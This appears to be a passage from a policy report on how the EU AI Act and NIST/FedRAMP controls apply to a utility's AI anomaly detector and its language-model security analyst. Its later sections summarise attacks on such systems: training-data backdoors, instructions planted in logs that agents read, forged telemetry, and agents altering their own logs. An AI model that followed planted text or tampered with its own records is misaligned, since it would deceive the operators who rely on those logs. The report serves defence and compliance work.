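The utility may be legally required to keep records of its detector's behaviour, depending on where the utility is and what the detector is for. In the European Union, the AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) places binding duties on AI systems it classes as high-risk. In the United States, the main official text is SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security measures, or "controls". Federal agencies and the companies that sell them cloud services must follow it. For most other organisations, it is advice until a regulator or a contract makes it compulsory. For example, Tarleton State University's *AU-9* requires the university's own staff to follow NIST's main control on protecting logs.

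| Point of attack | Binding duties | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | AI Act, Article 15, for high-risk systems | NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks on AI, and allied guidance on AI data security |
| Live inputs | AI Act, Article 15, for high-risk systems | NIST's taxonomy |
| Configuration | NIST's CM controls, for US federal systems | The same controls, for everyone else |
| Stored logs | AI Act, Articles 12 and 19, for high-risk systems; NIST's AU controls, for US federal systems | NIST's AU controls, for everyone else |

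### Whether a cyber-defence tool is high-risk

An AI system can be high-risk under the Act because of its use (listed in Annex III) or because it belongs to a product that other EU safety laws (listed in Annex I) already regulate. The European Commission explains that Annex III includes safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, because their failure could endanger lives. *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*, part of the Act's own explanatory text, available on ai-act-law.eu, mentions systems for monitoring water pressure as a possible example and excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity.

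In its draft guidelines, the European Commission applies this distinction to electricity grids. AI that looks for anomalies in a grid's operating data is high-risk if it supports decisions about matters such as grid stability or shutdowns, but AI that monitors the grid's network traffic solely for cybersecurity is not. By analogy, the utility's tank detector would probably be high-risk, while the language-model analyst that reads its SIEM would not. This could change in the final guidelines.

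The word "solely" makes some systems hard to classify. The tank detector can reveal both a leak and a forged reading. A supplier that sold it only for detecting forged readings might argue that it was a cybersecurity tool. The Act defines a system's purpose by what the provider says in its instructions, sales material and technical documents, so identical software could be high-risk from one supplier and not from another. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* lists supervising another safety system among the functions the draft guidelines treat as protective. That might matter if the utility let its analyst shut down the tank's safety controls.

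A cybersecurity tool may also be high-risk because of the product it is in. Digital Watch's *AI cybersecurity in devices deemed high-risk by European Commission* reports on a Commission document that applies this reasoning to wireless devices. An AI component that protects a wireless level gauge from intruders could then be high-risk, although the analyst protecting the whole utility is not. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* (2026) explains that a recent EU amendment took the opposite approach to industrial machines, moving machinery to a part of Annex I where the sector's own rules take precedence.

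### The postponed dates

That amendment, published in the Official Journal of the European Union as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) and called the "Digital Omnibus on AI", also postponed the high-risk duties. The duties for Annex III systems now begin on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, includes critical infrastructure in this group, so the new date probably applies to the tank detector. For AI built into products covered by Annex I, which would include the wireless gauge, the duties begin on 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

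Systems on the market before these dates are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must still comply, by August 2030 according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). A publicly owned utility might therefore have almost three more years to make an old detector comply.

Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) notes that organisations must still take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI. This duty already applies and isn't limited to high-risk systems, so it covers the people who use the utility's AI analyst.

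### Record-keeping without tamper evidence

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their life. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system in use, and follow its performance after sale (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 12*). The article sets minimum log contents only for certain biometric systems, whose logs must include details such as the times of each use and the people who checked the results.

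Article 12 does not require the logs to be tamper-evident. A system could satisfy the article's wording by writing its verdicts to an ordinary text file that an administrator could rewrite without leaving a trace.

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance, and a provider might protect its logs as part of meeting this duty. But the duty concerns outsiders, so it doesn't cover a company that rewrites its own log to hide a mistake, which Merkle trees and independent witnesses address.

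Under Article 19, the provider must keep the logs it controls for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Article 26 sets the same minimum for organisations that use the system. Some intrusions last much longer than six months. Salt Typhoon kept its access to one company's equipment for more than three years, so a company that deleted its logs after six months could have lost all record of how the group got in.

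The Act also leaves what the logs should contain largely open to interpretation. appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping* suggests recording each result the system produces and giving every training dataset and training run a unique identifier. An investigator who suspected poisoning could then find the exact data used to train a particular version of the detector. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls aren't enough when people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from confusion over who was supposed to check what.

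Official technical standards could settle these questions and also require tamper evidence. Data Protection Report says the postponement gives the EU's standards committee time to publish them. Until the standards are published, each provider must decide how much protection its logs need.

### Duties and advice on poisoned data

Article 15 lists data poisoning, model poisoning (corrupting ready-made components used in training) and inputs designed to cause mistakes. Providers must take measures "where appropriate" to prevent, detect, respond to and control such attacks. *Recital 76*, an explanatory text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, also mentions attacks that exploit training data.

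The article doesn't set a minimum success rate for defences, and experiments suggest that a high one would be hard to meet. In Utomo and colleagues' tests, a common sanitiser caught less than a third of the poisoned files for three of the four kinds of trigger. A provider could install that sanitiser, document it and argue that it had taken an appropriate measure, even though the backdoor would probably still work.

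In May 2025, US, Australian, New Zealand and British agencies published more specific but non-binding guidance. It recommends recording where training data came from, checking the data with hashes and using digital signatures to authenticate later revisions. These measures protect data against changes made after collection. They would not have stopped Severi and colleagues' backdoor attack, because the poisoned programs already contained the trigger when they were collected, so their hashes would match. Recording each file's origin could still help the defender limit how much of the training data comes from one source.

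NIST's taxonomy, by Vassilev and colleagues, is also voluntary. It is most useful for giving providers and buyers a common vocabulary, so that a contract can state which attacks a supplier has tested. It doesn't certify any defence, and it describes how often published defences have failed, which is a reason not to treat it as a checklist.

### How strictly NIST protects logs and settings

The NIST controls are more detailed than the AI Act, but the strongest ones apply only to the most sensitive systems. FedRAMP, the US programme that assesses cloud services for federal use, sorts its requirements into classes. Classes C and D correspond to the older "moderate" and "high" levels, according to Elevate Consult's *FedRAMP Controls*. Class B has the fewest requirements of the three classes in the table, which combines FedRAMP's *Audit and Accountability (AU)* and *Configuration Management (CM)*.

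| Control | Requirement | Classes |
|---|---|---|
| AU-5 | Alert staff when logging fails | B, C, D |
| AU-9 | Protect logs and logging tools from unauthorised access, changes and deletion | B, C, D |
| AU-9(2) | Store logs on a physically separate system or component | D |
| AU-9(3) | Protect the integrity of logs with cryptography | D |
| AU-9(1) | Write logs to media that can't be overwritten | None |
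| AU-9(5) | Require two people to approve moving or deleting logs | None |
| CM-5 | Restrict who can change the system | B, C, D |
| CM-3(2) | Test changes before completing them | C, D |
| CM-5(4) | Require two people to approve changes | None |
| CM-14 | Refuse software and firmware without an approved signature | D |

A Class C service can therefore meet FedRAMP's requirements without tamper-evident logs. NIST also recommends cryptographic protection and separate storage only for high-impact systems, as Open Security Architecture shows. Canada's version of the control, in myctrl.tools' *AU-9(3) Protection Of Audit Information*, calls cryptographic protection a specialised or advanced capability that not all systems need.

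Even at Class D, the wording is loose. AU-9(3) doesn't require forward security, so a server could comply by tagging every entry with one fixed key that an intruder could steal. AU-9(2) lets the organisation choose how often to copy its logs, so nightly copies would comply, but Mishra and Sekar's exploits gained full control of a machine within 15 milliseconds.

The rules for configuration have a similar gap. CM-14 covers software and firmware that the organisation selects, which might include a model file but would not obviously include an alarm threshold or a system prompt. Thresholds and prompts fall under CM-6, which requires organisations to monitor and control changes to settings but doesn't mention signatures. FedRAMP also accepts a hash if no signature is available, but a hash protects less well unless it is stored securely.

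NIST's discussion of AU-9, in STIGViewer's *Protection of Audit Information*, counts log settings as audit information, which is helpful for systems that analyse other systems. An intruder who shortened the utility's log retention from 90 days to 7 would therefore be tampering with something the control protects, even before any entry disappeared.

FedRAMP's *Change Management* (2026) tells cloud providers to log and monitor all modifications and, wherever reasonable, to make changes by redeploying version-controlled resources rather than editing running systems. Regular redeployment would remove an unauthorised change made directly on a running detector, but not one made in the stored version.

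### Logs of what AI agents do

NIST wrote these controls for computer systems in general, so they don't cover everything an investigator would want to know about an AI agent. AU-3 requires a log entry to show what happened, when and where it happened, its source and outcome, and who was involved. It doesn't specifically require the text the agent read or the version of its model, although an organisation can add such fields.

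*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that run networks and computer systems, proposes a fuller minimum record. It includes the policy version in force, the evidence the agent retrieved and where it came from, every tool call with its inputs and outputs, the proposed and actual changes, and the checks that allowed them. The survey also recommends linking these records with hashes. This is non-binding academic advice.

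An agent shouldn't be able to alter its own log. AU-9 forbids unauthorised changes, but if the utility's analyst agent runs under an administrator's account, the system may treat its edits as authorised. AU-9(4), which applies to Classes C and D, allows only a chosen group of privileged users to manage logging. The control doesn't mention agents, so the organisation itself has to keep them out of that group.

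Responsibility for an agent's actions is another weak point. AU-10, a Class D control, requires irrefutable evidence of who performed certain actions, including actions by a process working on a person's behalf. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) reviewed 89 sources in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* and argued that people should be able to trace every important action to a human, confirm that the human had delegated it, and contest it afterwards. They found few documented deployments that reliably made all three possible.

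### Recommended controls and tested ones

Bilal and colleagues match six threats to operational agents with controls and with "measurable tests", which are measurements that researchers could make, not results. The table compares theAI controls recommended for every threat except data theft with evidence from experiments and incidents.

| Threat | Recommended controls | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Planted instructions | Separate instructions from data, clean the inputs, add checks the model can't bypass | Labels and scrubbing reduced Pandey and Bhujang's attacks but didn't stop them |
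| False telemetry | Compare logs, metrics and traces; take independent measurements | *HunterAgent* tested a related comparison, which reduced the effect of forged records |
| Corrupted repair instructions | Sign or review documents; filter them by owner and age | None of the log experiments tested this |
| Text that makes the model refuse | Limit refusals; have a fallback | A fallback model worked in one real investigation, at Hugging Face |
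| Excessive permissions | Limit tools; require approval for changes | Jing's full system cut successful attacks from 98.3% to 7.7% |

Only one study in the survey, Pasquini and colleagues' attack on AIOps agents, directly tested false telemetry against an operational agent. Much of the other security evidence comes from general-purpose agents. The survey cites a comparison of two ways of connecting agents to tools, which covered 3,250 attack scenarios and found that the design affected how attackers could get in. This result is useful to designers, but it doesn't show how often the utility's own analyst would fail.

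The recommended comparison of telemetry is untested. Bilal and colleagues propose calculating how far the metrics, traces and logs disagree, and requiring more evidence or restricting the agent's actions if the disagreement exceeds a threshold set on clean data. They acknowledge that related sources can agree and still be wrong, as the tank's three gauges would if an attacker lowered all their readings equally. FedRAMP already requires organisations in Classes C and D to correlate logs from different stores, under AU-6(3), but the stated aim is a wider view of events rather than the detection of false records.

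Experts often recommend human approval, but there is little evidence for it. None of the experiments on log-reading agents measured how often a person would reject a harmful repair that an agent proposed. Bilal and colleagues found no study mainly about how people work with an operational agent over a long period, and they warn that tiredness, time pressure and misplaced trust could make approval a formality. There is also little evidence for the duty to support staff's understanding of AI, or for the six-month minimum for keeping logs, which no experiment has compared with a longer period. The argument for requiring two people to approve a change is based on a calculation about stolen keys, not on an experiment.

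Some defences with experimental support are missing from the requirements. Neither the AI Act nor the NIST controls on logs and configuration specifically require:

- **Tagging or copying log entries within milliseconds**, although KennyLoggings and WinSeal showed that this is practical.
- **A limit on lost entries.** AU-5 requires an alert when logging fails, but it doesn't set a maximum share of entries that a system may lose. QuickLog2 lost more than 90% of entries in some stress tests while it was still running.
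- **Industrial tests that remember past errors**, which limited hidden attacks better than stateless tests in a water-treatment testbed.
- **Removing outsiders' text before an agent reads it**, which stopped all of Pasquini and colleagues' original attacks.

Requiring the last of these everywhere would be a mistake, because security analysts often need to read what an attacker sent. AU-7, which applies to Classes C and D, also prohibits tools that condense logs from altering the original content or its order in time. A language model's summary has to meet the same condition, so to comply, the utility would need to keep the original log entries behind every summary.
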